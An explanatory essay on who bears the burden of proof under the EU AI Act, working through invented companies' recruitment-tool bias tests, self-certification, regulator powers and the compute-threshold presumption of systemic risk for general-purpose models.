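# Who has to prove compliance under the EU AI Act, and whether the arrangement could work between states

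## What it means to put the burden of proof on a provider

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act sets rules for AI on the European market. It has been in force since August 2024, though its duties begin in stages. Companies that supply certain AI systems and models must test them, document the results, keep the records and give them to regulators who ask. This only partly fits the way people often describe it, as a reversed burden of proof in which the company has to show that its product is safe and nobody has to show that it is dangerous. The term "burden of proof" covers two different burdens, and the Act mostly reverses one of them.

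The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a regulator suspects that a newly released model gives real help to people who want to make a biological weapon. The company holds nearly all the relevant evidence, including the training records, test results and the model, and hands it over when the regulator asks. The model refused to answer in some tests but gave a persistent tester detailed instructions in others, and experts disagree on whether those instructions would have helped anyone without training. More testing would take months and might not settle the question.

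The company in this story has already met one burden, the *burden of production*, which is the duty to put evidence forward, by handing over complete and honest records. It would have met this burden even if the records had been alarming, and a company with a harmless model can fail it by keeping no records or sending only half of them. In a paper for an OECD (2024) roundtable on proof in competition cases, the term is "evidentiary burden", meaning the actual process of producing evidence. Competition lawyers justify placing this burden on companies by proof proximity, the principle that whoever has the evidence, or can get it most easily, should bring it. AI developers fit that description about as well as anyone could. Lawyers normally speak of this burden inside a dispute, but many of the AI Act's duties start before any regulator suspects a problem, so here the term has to cover making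 the evidence as well as presenting it.

The *burden of persuasion* is the risk of losing if the evidence leaves the question undecided. The model in the story stays on sale if the regulator carries this burden, but if the company carries it, the company must change or withdraw the model even though nobody has shown that it is dangerous. Legal systems have default rules on who carries the burden, which the study *Access To Evidence* applies to the EU's ban on cartels. According to the study, a party that claims a right in private law loses if the fact it relies on remains in doubt. In administrative law the public authority loses unless a statute provides otherwise, and in criminal law the presumption of innocence applies. A regulator therefore carries the burden by default, and anyone who thinks the AI Act moved it has to point to the provision that does this.

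Different parties can bear the two burdens. In a 1981 ruling on job discrimination, the US Supreme Court held that the accused employer had only to produce evidence for its side, while the employee had to persuade the court throughout. EU competition law, under which the Commission has fined companies for decades, starts similarly. In a judgment that Competition Policy International's *The Commission’s Burden of Proof in Article 101(1) TFEU* examines, the Court of Justice held that the Commission must prove the infringements it finds, with evidence that meets "the requisite legal standard". Even there, the exact division of the burdens is disputed. In *The Allocation of the Legal Burden in Article 101 TFEU Cases*, Kalintiri argues, partly from the presumption of innocence, for re-reading the EU's competition regulation so that the whole burden of persuasion falls on the Commission and companies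 have only to produce evidence.

The *standard of proof* is how convincing the evidence must be before a fact counts as established. It is separate from the burden of persuasion, but it affects how often that burden decides the outcome. Let *p* be the probability that the model is unsafe, as judged by the decision-maker after reading all the evidence, and let *s* be the standard. If the regulator carries the burden of persuasion, it wins when *p* is above *s*. If the company carries it, the company wins when 1 − *p* is above *s*. With *s* at 0.5, the two rules give different results only at an exact tie. With *s* at 0.9, they differ for every *p* from 0.1 to 0.9. Courts do not calculate like this, and an official with contradictory safety tests would struggle to put any number on *p*. Still, the allocation of the burden decides most cases when the standard is high and the evidence is poor,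 as it often is for the most advanced models.

It also matters what has to be proved. No company could prove that its model will never help anyone do harm. Lawyers call a demand for impossible proof a *probatio diabolica*, or devil's proof, and one usual remedy is to move the burden to the other side. The AI Act requires something less demanding. *Compliance and Enforcement in the AIA through AI* (Micklitz and Sartor, 2024) points out that the Act measures compliance against the "generally acknowledged state of the art". This is the least strict of three levels that lawyers traditionally distinguish, below the state of science and technology and, at the top, the state of the science. A company that has done what competent developers generally do can meet the Act's test and still have a product that goes wrong.

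A *presumption* moves one of these burdens. It lets a decision-maker treat one fact as established once someone has proved another, unless the other side rebuts it. In an example the UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal gave in 2002, a company that sells below its average variable cost may be treated as engaging in predatory pricing if it offers no rebuttal. The authority proves the prices, and the company then has to explain them. Another OECD paper on competition law describes presumptions as an instrument for allocating the burden of bringing arguments and evidence. The burden of persuasion can stay where it was, but some presumptions move it too, so the wording of each one matters. The AI Act has presumptions that work against companies and others that work for them. A very large amount of training computation counts against a model's developer, while a company that follows an officially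 referenced European standard benefits from a *presumption of conformity* with the requirements that standard covers.

### Systems, models and providers

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose AI models. *Article 3* defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can build into many different systems. For example, a program that ranks job applicants is an AI system, and the language model underneath it, which could also write poems or computer code, is a general-purpose model.

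Within each kind, some duties are much heavier than others. The Act prohibits a few uses of AI systems. It puts heavy requirements on high-risk systems, which are those used for a listed purpose such as recruitment or in a regulated product such as a medical device. Some other systems must meet transparency rules, and the rest have only voluntary codes. All providers of general-purpose models must document certain information, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. Providers of the most advanced models, called models with systemic risk, must also address dangers of large-scale harm, such as chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control.

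Most of these duties fall on the *provider*, the company or body that develops a system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. A company can be a provider even if it gives the model away, or if it hires a contractor to write the software and then sells it under its own brand. An employer that only uses a recruitment tool is a *deployer*, which has different and generally lighter duties.

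A single product can have more than one provider. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a guide from an international law firm, notes that the provider of a system and the provider of the model inside it can be different companies, each with its own obligations, and that a company that modifies someone else's model sometimes becomes the provider of the modified version. The start-up that sells the recruitment tool may then need evidence that only the model's developer has. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act, addresses part of this problem. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. If a company turns someone else's system into a high-risk one, the original provider must share technical documentation, known limitations and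 failure modes, and allow access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one.

National regulators called market surveillance authorities check most AI systems. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Under Article 3, any reference to the AI Office in the Act means the Commission. The Digital Omnibus also made the AI Office the only enforcer for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems that belong to a very large online platform or search engine, with exceptions for regulated products and some public uses. The AI Office therefore normally oversees a chatbot from the company that trained the underlying model. A national authority normally oversees a recruitment tool that a start-up builds on another company's model. The European Data Protection Supervisor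 oversees the EU's own institutions.

### The origin in product-safety law

The rules for high-risk systems come from the law on goods such as toys and medical devices. Micklitz and Sartor trace the model to 1985, when the European Community adopted its New Approach to technical regulation. Recital 9 of the EU AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, ties the high-risk rules to the New Legislative Framework, the modern version of that approach.

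In outline, the legislator writes general requirements and European standards bodies turn them into technical detail. The maker checks its own product, compiles a file of evidence, declares that the product conforms, puts the CE marking on it and sells it. For some products, a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a state has designated for the task, must carry out the check before the product is sold. Authorities inspect goods that are already on the market and can order their withdrawal.

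Article 3 of the AI Act defines *conformity assessment* as the "process of demonstrating" whether a high-risk system fulfils the requirements. The provider usually demonstrates this to itself, although the definition sounds as if it places a burden of persuasion on the provider. *Recital 125*, on the European Commission's AI Act site, explains that professional certifiers have experience in product safety, whereas the risks of AI are different. "At least in an initial phase", providers of systems outside regulated products should therefore, as a general rule, do the assessment "under [their] own responsibility", except for biometric systems.

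Under the product-safety model, a product goes on sale on the basis of the maker's own declaration, and a regulator considers any doubts later, if it looks at all. Under a licensing system, an applicant who leaves the authority in doubt gets no licence, so the applicant bears the risk of inconclusive evidence. Micklitz and Sartor describe the Act as "privatising law-making and law enforcement" within a broad public framework, and link it to accountability, the idea from data-protection law that a company must be able to demonstrate its compliance on request. Their account fits the burden of production very well, but leaves open who loses when the demonstration is unconvincing.

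The Act defines conformity assessment only for high-risk systems, and its CE marking applies only to them. The provider of a general-purpose model does not go through the declaration procedure before release, but it has to document the model and, if the model is among the most capable, assess and reduce its risks.

### When the duties begin

The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, except the deadline for older models, which is in *Article 111* of the Act.

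| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on systems that generate sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Compliance deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as recruitment |
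| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices |

For a year, then, model providers had duties that the Commission could not yet enforce. During that time, the AI Office received information and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission still describes these talks as "a first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. Those powers include requesting information, accessing a model to evaluate it, imposing fines, and ordering a provider to restrict a model or take it off the market.

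The rules for high-risk systems apply later than the legislators first planned. In the recitals of the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council explained that technical standards, national authorities and assessment arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The missing standards affect the burden of proof because, without a referenced standard, a provider has no presumption of conformity to rely on and must make its own case on every requirement.

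Under Article 111, a high-risk system that is on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. As of October 2026, no authority can yet enforce the high-risk requirements, so any account of who carries the burden of proof under them is an interpretation of the text, though there is already some practice for models.

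### Four questions for the cases

A "reversed burden" can mean that the regulated company carries the burden of production, the burden of persuasion or both, and a single law may assign the two burdens differently at different stages. Four questions help to establish which meaning applies.

A duty to run tests and write up the results requires the provider to create evidence before anyone complains. Without that duty, a regulator with broad powers to demand documents may find that the provider never wrote any.

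The burden also depends on who must hand over the compliance file, to whom, and when. A provider may have to keep the file for years without any official ever opening it. According to *Access To Evidence*, duties to cooperate are admissible only if they respect the principle that nobody has to incriminate themselves, so a company has more room to object the closer a proceeding comes to punishment.

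The party with the burden of persuasion loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Which party bears that burden can depend on the decision at stake. A company might have to convince the Commission to move its model out of a stricter category, while the Commission has to establish an infringement before it fines the same company. The Commission imposes the fine itself, and the Court of Justice can review the decision.

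A provider that fails to prove compliance may only be ordered to run another test, which costs little. If it faces withdrawal from a market of some 450 million people, it stands to lose far more and will contest every doubtful point in the file.

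## A recruitment system whose provider certifies it

Alder is an invented company in Ghent with 60 employees and yearly turnover of €8 million. It sells a program that reads CVs, scores each applicant against a job description and shortlists the highest scorers. Annex III of the AI Act lists software that analyses and filters job applications, so the program is a high-risk system and Alder is its provider. Before the launch in March 2028, three months after the duties for listed uses begin, Alder must have tested the program, written a long file about it and declared that it meets the law. No regulator or outside assessor has to check any of this before the first customer uses the program.

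### The seven requirements

Articles 9 to 15 contain seven requirements, one per article. *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025) describes them as a single framework of technical checks, non-technical checks and documentation duties.

Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs for the program's whole life. According to AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), an archive copy of the law, the provider must identify, estimate and take measures against known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Alder might record that the program could mark down people who took parental leave. Because the duty extends to foreseeable misuse, Alder might add that a busy recruiter could reject everyone below the shortlist without opening a CV. Article 9 covers only risks that better design or better information could reasonably reduce.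 Any remaining risk must be one that "is judged to be acceptable". Article 9 does not specify who makes that judgment, and in Alder's case Alder makes it.

Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Under Article 12, the program must be able to log events automatically. Article 13 requires instructions for the employer that include how accurate the program is and, "when appropriate", how well it works for particular groups. Article 14 requires human oversight, so a recruiter must be able to understand the program's limits and overrule it. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

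The articles repeatedly use words such as "appropriate" and "reasonably", each of which leaves a decision to the provider. The legislators could hardly avoid such words, because the same articles also cover exam marking and credit scoring.

### One test in numbers

Article 9 also requires the provider to define metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, then test the system against them before launch. Suppose Alder keeps 2,000 past applications out of the training data. A panel of recruiters reads them without seeing the program's scores and judges 400 men and 400 women suitable. The program's results below are invented for this example.

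| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Shortlisted | 380 (38%) | 300 (30%) |
| Suitable applicants whom the program rejects | 80 of 400 (20%) | 140 of 400 (35%) |
| Unsuitable applicants whom it shortlists | 60 of 600 (10%) | 40 of 600 (7%) |
| Correct decisions | 860 (86%) | 820 (82%) |
| Share of the shortlist that is suitable | 84% | 87% |

This program harms suitable women by turning away 35% of them, compared with only 20% of suitable men. Alder could instead report a smaller difference, 86% accuracy for men and 82% for women, or point out that the women on the shortlist are slightly more often suitable than the men. Article 10 requires Alder to look for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and to take appropriate measures against them. It does not specify which of these rates to compare or how far apart they may be.

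Suppose that before the test Alder chose to measure the rejection rate among suitable applicants and to allow a difference of up to five percentage points between the sexes. The program fails. Alder discovers that it penalises gaps in employment, retrains it and runs the test again on new applications, with the same numbers of suitable men and women. The program now rejects 25% of suitable women and 20% of suitable men, so it just passes.

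The pass is weaker evidence than it looks, because 400 people per group is a small sample. The standard error of the difference is √(0.25 × 0.75/400 + 0.20 × 0.80/400), or about 0.029, so a 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from roughly −1 to 11 percentage points. The same test result could come from a program that treats men and women alike or from one with twice the permitted gap. Alder would need about 3,300 suitable applicants of each sex to reduce the margin of error from about six points to two. The Act does not specify whether the limit applies to the measured difference or to the upper end of the interval.

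The panel could also be wrong. If its members undervalue women who have taken leave, the program can copy their mistake and show no gap. Article 10 covers this only indirectly, by treating assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure as part of good data practice.

Comparing men and women is also legally easier, because EU data-protection law treats ethnic origin and health as special categories of data, but not sex. Under the new Article 4a, which replaced a similar rule in Article 10, Alder may process special-category data to find and correct bias only where this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not work. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias. A regulator who checks two years later may therefore find the test results in the file but be unable to repeat the test because the data are gone.

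### The file and the declaration

Article 11 requires Alder to prepare technical documentation before launch, keep it up to date and write it in such a way "as to demonstrate" that the system complies. Annex IV lists the minimum contents. Alder has to describe what the program optimises, which trade-offs its designers made, where the data came from and how people labelled them. It must state how accurate the program is for the groups it is meant for, name the metrics and explain why they are appropriate. It also has to describe foreseeable unintended outcomes, the arrangements for human oversight and the plan for monitoring the program after launch.

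Alder's choice of metric and its results therefore belong in the file. So does the failed first test, because Annex IV requires all test reports, dated and signed. The dates let a reader check that Alder set its five-point limit before it saw the results. Annex IV does not expressly require Alder to calculate the confidence interval. As a small company, Alder may fill in a simplified form, which the amendments of July 2026 also made available to somewhat larger firms.

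Besides the file, Alder needs a quality management system under Article 17, with written procedures for design, testing, data management, incident reporting and internal responsibility. Alder may scale the system to the company's size, provided the system stays rigorous enough for the program to comply.

Then Alder assesses itself. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires providers in most listed areas, including recruitment, to use a procedure called internal control, with no notified body. Alder could pay an outside auditor for reassurance, but Article 43 gives the audit no role. Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (2024), an online copy of the annex, sets out the short procedure. The provider checks that its quality system meets Article 17, examines its own file to assess the program against the requirements, and checks that the design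 process and the monitoring after launch are consistent with that file. Annex VI does not require a separate team or a new test.

Alder now signs an EU declaration of conformity under its sole responsibility, adds the CE marking, which can be digital for software, and registers itself and the program in an EU database. If Alder later makes a substantial modification to the program, it has to repeat the assessment. If the program continues to learn, changes that Alder planned and documented at the start do not count as substantial modifications.

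Article 18 requires Alder to keep the file, the quality-system records and the declaration for ten years after launch, until March 2038. Article 19 sets a minimum of only six months for the logs under Alder's control. The records of how the program treated real applicants could therefore disappear long before the test results.

### Standards and the presumption of conformity

A good technical standard would settle many of Alder's choices. If it fixed the metric and sample size for bias tests, Alder could follow it and would no longer have to defend its five points. Under Article 40, a system that follows a European standard is presumed to conform once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. Such a standard is called a harmonised standard.

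These standards are late. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) described the work of the responsible committee, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, as ongoing. When the Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026, partly for this reason, they also told the Commission to request, without undue delay, standards that would help companies comply with the AI Act and the older product laws together. A provider preparing in autumn 2026 for the December 2027 deadline has good reason to design its own tests now, although the eventual standard may require different ones.

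An authority can probably rebut the presumption, although Article 40 does not say so. Article 79 lists shortcomings in the standards themselves as a possible cause of non-compliance, which would make little sense if following a standard put a system beyond challenge. The authority could also show that Alder misapplied the standard, or that the standard does not cover the point in dispute. But once Alder has shown that it followed the standard, the authority has to produce the evidence against it. The wording on cybersecurity is stronger, because it uses "deemed", which lawyers often read as final. Under an amendment of July 2026, a system that meets certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, "shall be deemed to comply" with the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

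For biometric systems, who does the assessment also depends on the standards. Suppose a company sells software that recognises faces in a crowd. Under Article 43, it may choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards or, where applicable, common specifications, which the Commission can adopt as a substitute. If neither exists, or if the company has applied only part of a standard, a notified body must examine its quality system and technical documentation. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) notes that this assessment largely mirrors a procedure in the EU's general toolkit for product assessments.

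Under Annex VII, the notified body can require further evidence, and it runs its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it. It issues a certificate if it finds that the system conforms. With evidence as ambiguous as Alder's, the face-recognition company would probably get no certificate and could not sell its product, whereas Alder signs its own declaration and starts selling. The face-recognition company therefore bears the burden of persuasion in the Annex VII procedure as well as the burden of production.

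### Declaring a system not high-risk

Some providers can avoid the whole procedure. Under Article 6, a system in a listed area is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. It must also perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment, or do preparatory work for an assessment.

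Birch, another invented company, sells a tool that copies details from CVs into a uniform table, and relies on the exemption from high-risk classification for narrow procedural tasks. Alder cannot use this exemption because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, and scoring applicants on how well they would do a job is profiling.

Birch has to write down its reasoning before launch, register the tool and give the reasoning to any authority that asks for it. The original Act also required the registration to include a short summary of the grounds. The Parliament and Council removed that requirement in July 2026, along with the requirement to list the countries where the system is available. The register will still show which of the four descriptions Birch relied on, but a regulator will have to ask Birch for its reasoning.

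An authority that disagrees uses Article 80. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 80*, it must have "sufficient reason to consider" that the system is high-risk before it evaluates the classification. If it finds that Birch was wrong, it orders Birch to bring the tool into compliance. Birch also faces a fine if it misclassified the tool to escape the rules. The argument would probably be about details. For example, if the tool silently drops foreign diplomas that it cannot match to its table, it influences who gets an interview. Although Birch has to produce its reasoning, the authority has to show that the reasoning is wrong.

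### When the regulator comes

In 2029 a woman complains to the Belgian market surveillance authority after three of Alder's customers reject her. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, an online edition of the amended law, notes that affected people can do this under Article 85. They can also obtain an explanation of individual decisions based on a listed high-risk system under Article 86. A national equality body may also take an interest, and since the July amendments it can get Alder's documentation through the market surveillance authority if it needs the documentation for its work.

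The authority starts with a reasoned request. It must explain why it is asking, but it does not have to allege that the program has harmed anyone. Alder must then demonstrate that the program conforms to the requirements (Article 16(k)) and hand over all the information and documentation necessary to demonstrate this (Article 21).

If the file raises doubts, Article 74 gives the authority full access to the training, validation and test data that it needs for its task, remotely if appropriate. The authority can get the source code only if it needs the code to assess conformity and has either exhausted the tests and checks that it can run with the data and documents or found them insufficient.

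Suppose instead that Alder has no file to send. The European Commission's *Article 83* lists seven formal breaches, including a missing CE marking, an incorrect declaration, a missing registration and unavailable technical documentation. The authority tells the provider to correct the breach and may set a deadline. If the breach persists, the authority must restrict or prohibit the product's sale or have it taken off the market. Even a fair recruitment program can be removed this way, since nobody has to show that it is dangerous.

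If the file is complete but unconvincing, the next step is Article 79. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 79*, a law firm's copy of the text, shows that the procedure opens when the authority has "sufficient reason to consider" that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. General product law defines risk as the potential to cause harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable. The authority then evaluates the system against every requirement of the Act. If it finds non-compliance, it orders corrective action, which can mean withdrawal or recall. If the company does not do enough, the authority can provisionally restrict or prohibit the system, as the European Commission's *Article 79* explains. A plausible risk is therefore enough to start the procedure, but the authority must find a breach of the rules before it can order corrective action. The EU's general regulation on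 market surveillance, which also applies, allows corrective measures for non-conformity even without a risk.

Under Article 82, an authority can also act against a program that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. Because there is no breach to rely on, the authority has to find that the risk exists.

| Step | What the authority has to show | Proof of danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Request to demonstrate conformity (16(k), 21) | Reasons for the request | No |
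| Access to data (74) | That it needs the data for its task | No |
| Access to source code (74) | That it needs the code and that other checks were not enough | No |
| Formal breach (83) | That an item such as the file or the CE marking is missing or wrong | No |
| Wrong "not high-risk" classification (80) | That the system is high-risk | Sometimes, because the exemption depends partly on risk; profiling is enough by itself |
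| Non-compliant system that presents a risk (79) | Sufficient reason to suspect a risk, then a breach | Only enough to open the evaluation |
| Compliant system that presents a risk (82) | That the risk exists despite compliance | Yes |

Alder's second test would be a hard case under Article 79. The authority would read the file, calculate the interval from −1 to 11 points and be unable to tell whether the program treats women worse. It could pay for a bigger test to try to prove that the program does. Or it could argue that Alder has broken Article 11, because documentation that leaves the question open does not "demonstrate" compliance. The authority would still have to establish a breach, but it could do so by pointing to the gap in Alder's evidence, so Alder would in effect bear the burden of persuasion.

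It is uncertain whether a court would accept this argument. Article 11 can be read as requiring complete and clear documents, in which case Alder has complied, and a five-point limit may well be "appropriate" under Article 9. A court might also accept the argument more readily for an order to run a larger test than for a fine. No authority can make the argument before December 2027.

### Whether self-assessment produces more than paperwork

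Critics expect providers to put their effort into the file and neglect the product. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this, in which a vendor chooses how open its system is to inspection and how much to spend on reducing harm. Customers insist on a visible minimum of openness, so the vendor meets it and goes no further. How much it spends on reducing harm depends on the penalty and on how likely somebody is to find evidence against it. Customers who would find it expensive to switch products have little reason to look for such evidence, since they could do little with it.

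In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, harm occurs with a probability of 0.6 if the vendor does nothing. When switching is expensive and nobody audits independently, the vendor reduces the probability to 0.37. Easier switching lowers it to 0.27, and adding independent audits lowers it to zero. The vendor satisfies the same documentation requirement in all three cases. Burnat and Davidson chose the input values for illustration, so the results don't show how large the effect would be in Europe. The paper's evidence from practice comes from other scholars' work, including a study that found widespread partial compliance with AI companies' voluntary commitments to the White House. Those commitments carried no legal penalties, so the study is a weak guide to compliance with the AI Act, which does impose them.

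The checklist that Buscemi and colleagues drew up from the Act and existing standards gives the critics some support of a different kind. It separates tests of how a system behaves from controls, which concern procedures, safeguards and documents. Five of the seven checks for robustness and safety are tests, but all seven for human oversight are controls. An assessor using this list would confirm that a recruiter can overrule Alder's program, but might never measure how often recruiters do so when it is wrong.

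One argument for letting Alder certify its own system is that many companies sell such software, and the Act's drafters doubted that professional certifiers knew enough about AI to examine all of them at the start. Another is that outside assessment has its own weaknesses. Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body, report that other scholars have criticised its reliance on private bodies under contract to the providers they assess. An assessor paid by Alder might read the same file and approve the same five points.

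Defenders can also say that the model's worst case leaves out the authority's powers. A regulator can demand Alder's data and run an independent test, and Burnat and Davidson find that sufficiently strong audit rights work however locked in the customers are. This is a good answer if regulators actually inspect. The amended Act caps fines for most breaches at 3% of turnover or €15 million, and for smaller companies the lower figure applies, so Alder risks at most €240,000. If the larger bias test would cost €50,000, the fine alone makes the test worthwhile only if Alder sees at least a 21% chance of being caught and paying the maximum. The cap for giving an authority misleading information is lower still, at 1% of turnover, or €80,000 for Alder, so it does little to deter Alder from leaving the failed first test out of the file. Losing customers or having to withdraw the program would cost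 far more, and rejected applicants may sue for damages, but these threats also depend on someone checking the program.

Article 43 lets the Commission extend assessment by notified bodies to recruitment and the other listed areas without a new law. The Commission must consider how well internal control has prevented or reduced risks, and whether notified bodies have the capacity to do the assessments. Nobody can measure how well internal control works under the Act until the duties have applied for some time, so Alder will probably have signed its declaration well before the Commission has any evidence on whether such declarations work.

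## A model above the compute threshold: rebutting the presumption of systemic risk

Cedar, a third invented company, is about to train a language model with 200 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Alder could certify its own program and start selling, but Cedar begins with a presumption against it. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have *high-impact capabilities* if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as a multiplication. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. A model that has them is classified as having systemic risk, and its provider must assess and reduce the danger of large-scale harm. The presumption applies even if nobody has shown that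 Cedar's model can do anything dangerous or that it works well.

### Counting the operations

By a common rule of thumb, training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the model. For Cedar this gives 6 × (200 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 1.8 × 10^25 operations, which is 80% above the threshold.

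The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept this rule for some large "dense" language models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many other models use only some of their parameters at a time. If Cedar's model used 20 billion of its 200 billion for each token, the true figure would be about 1.8 × 10^24, well below the threshold. Cedar can also estimate its compute by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the average utilisation. With 10,000 H100 chips at half their peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, the run would take 42 days and cross the threshold after 23. Under either method, the provider's best judgement must be that the estimate is accurate to within 30%. Cedar is above the threshold even if its figure is 30% too high, but a company that reports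 9 × 10^24 may also have crossed it.

The rule of thumb covers a single training run, but the threshold applies to all the compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Suppose another developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens, which takes 8.4 × 10^24 operations. The developer then has the model write 10 trillion tokens of private training text and trains it further on the best tenth. Writing takes about two operations per parameter per token, so generating the text adds 2 × 10^24 operations, and the extra training adds 0.6 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the presumption applies. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this total includes the compute used to write the discarded text. Without it, the total would be 9.2 × 10^24, below the threshold.

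Providers may leave tests of the model, failed experiments and publicly available synthetic text out of the compute count. They may also leave out the training of a parent model in distillation, a technique for transferring a large model's abilities to a smaller one. A distilled model can therefore have a low count even if it inherits much of its parent's ability.

If Cedar keeps training its model after launch, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new compute to the total. Under an indicative rule, another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. For Cedar's model, a third is 6 × 10^24 operations, equivalent to training the whole model on another 5 trillion tokens. A company that can neither find out nor estimate Cedar's compute uses a third of 10^25 operations as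 the threshold instead. The presumption of systemic risk carries over to the modified version, so the new provider has to notify the Commission too. In 2025 the Commission thought few modifications were that large.

### Notification and rebuttal

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Developers allocate computing power long before training ends, so under the guidelines, Cedar should estimate its total before the main run starts. The two-week period will therefore probably begin before training does. The notification must give the estimated number of operations to two significant figures and explain how Cedar arrived at it.

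When Cedar notifies the European Commission, it may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The most obvious argument is that the model will not be among the most advanced. Cedar may well have to argue this before the model exists. The Commission places "the burden of adducing evidence" on the provider and expects benchmark results or forecasts of them. It also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that affects capability, such as the training data and the tools the model will use.

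Suppose Cedar forecasts that its model will score 60% on a set of hard reasoning problems, where the leading models score 85%. That gap is a sensible argument against the presumption, because the level that counts as "most advanced" rises as other developers improve their models. The Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the compute threshold. But on a test of practical virology, Cedar forecasts 78%, give or take five points, and the leading models score 80%. Neither the Act nor the guidelines specify how many capabilities must match those of the most advanced models, so the Commission cannot tell from the file whether Cedar's model belongs in the stricter category.

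Cedar would probably lose. Under Article 52, the Commission rejects a provider's arguments if they are not sufficiently substantiated and the provider "was not able to demonstrate" that the model poses no systemic risk. Under the guidelines, a provider making an argument about capabilities must be "manifestly calling into question" the presumption, so raising a reasonable doubt is not enough. Cedar therefore has the burden of persuasion as well as the burden of production. It could argue that because Article 52 joins the two conditions for rejection with "and", the Commission may not reject a well-substantiated argument merely because it is inconclusive. No court has yet ruled on that reading.

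Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send Cedar a draft decision, hear its response and let it see the file. The extra duties apply while the Commission decides. If it accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs Cedar, which must notify again if the facts change substantially. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the Act gives Cedar no express right to try again with real test results, though Cedar could challenge the decision in the EU courts. A rejection puts the model in a stricter category but does not establish that Cedar has broken any rule. Failing to notify, by contrast, is a breach that the Commission can punish with a fine.

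As of October 2026, there appears to be no public record of a provider attempting a rebuttal. Some providers have probably notified the Commission, because it expected those that had trained or were training such models by 2 August 2025 to do so within two weeks of that date. Article 52 requires the Commission to ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but no official list seems to have appeared.

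### Whether capability is enough

Article 51 classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities. On the plain wording, Cedar and the Commission can argue about little except how capable the model is. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient, because Article 3 defines systemic risk separately. Under that definition, the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities and have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to interests such as public health. It must also be able to spread at scale through products built on the model. If high-impact capabilities were enough, they point out, one of the most advanced models would qualify even if near-perfect guardrails prevented it from posing a systemic risk.

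The European Commission's guidelines partly support this reading, since they let a provider argue that a model poses no systemic risk despite its high-impact capabilities. But they do not accept safeguards as a ground for that argument, which rules out the guardrails example. The Commission's position makes practical sense, because if strong safeguards took a model out of the category, its provider would no longer have a duty under these rules to keep them working.

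The disagreement affects what each side has to prove. If capability is enough, the operation count triggers the presumption and Cedar has to rebut it. If systemic risk is a separate condition, the presumption in Article 51 covers only part of the case, and by default a public authority has to prove the rest. The Commission would then need evidence of how Cedar's model could cause large-scale harm.

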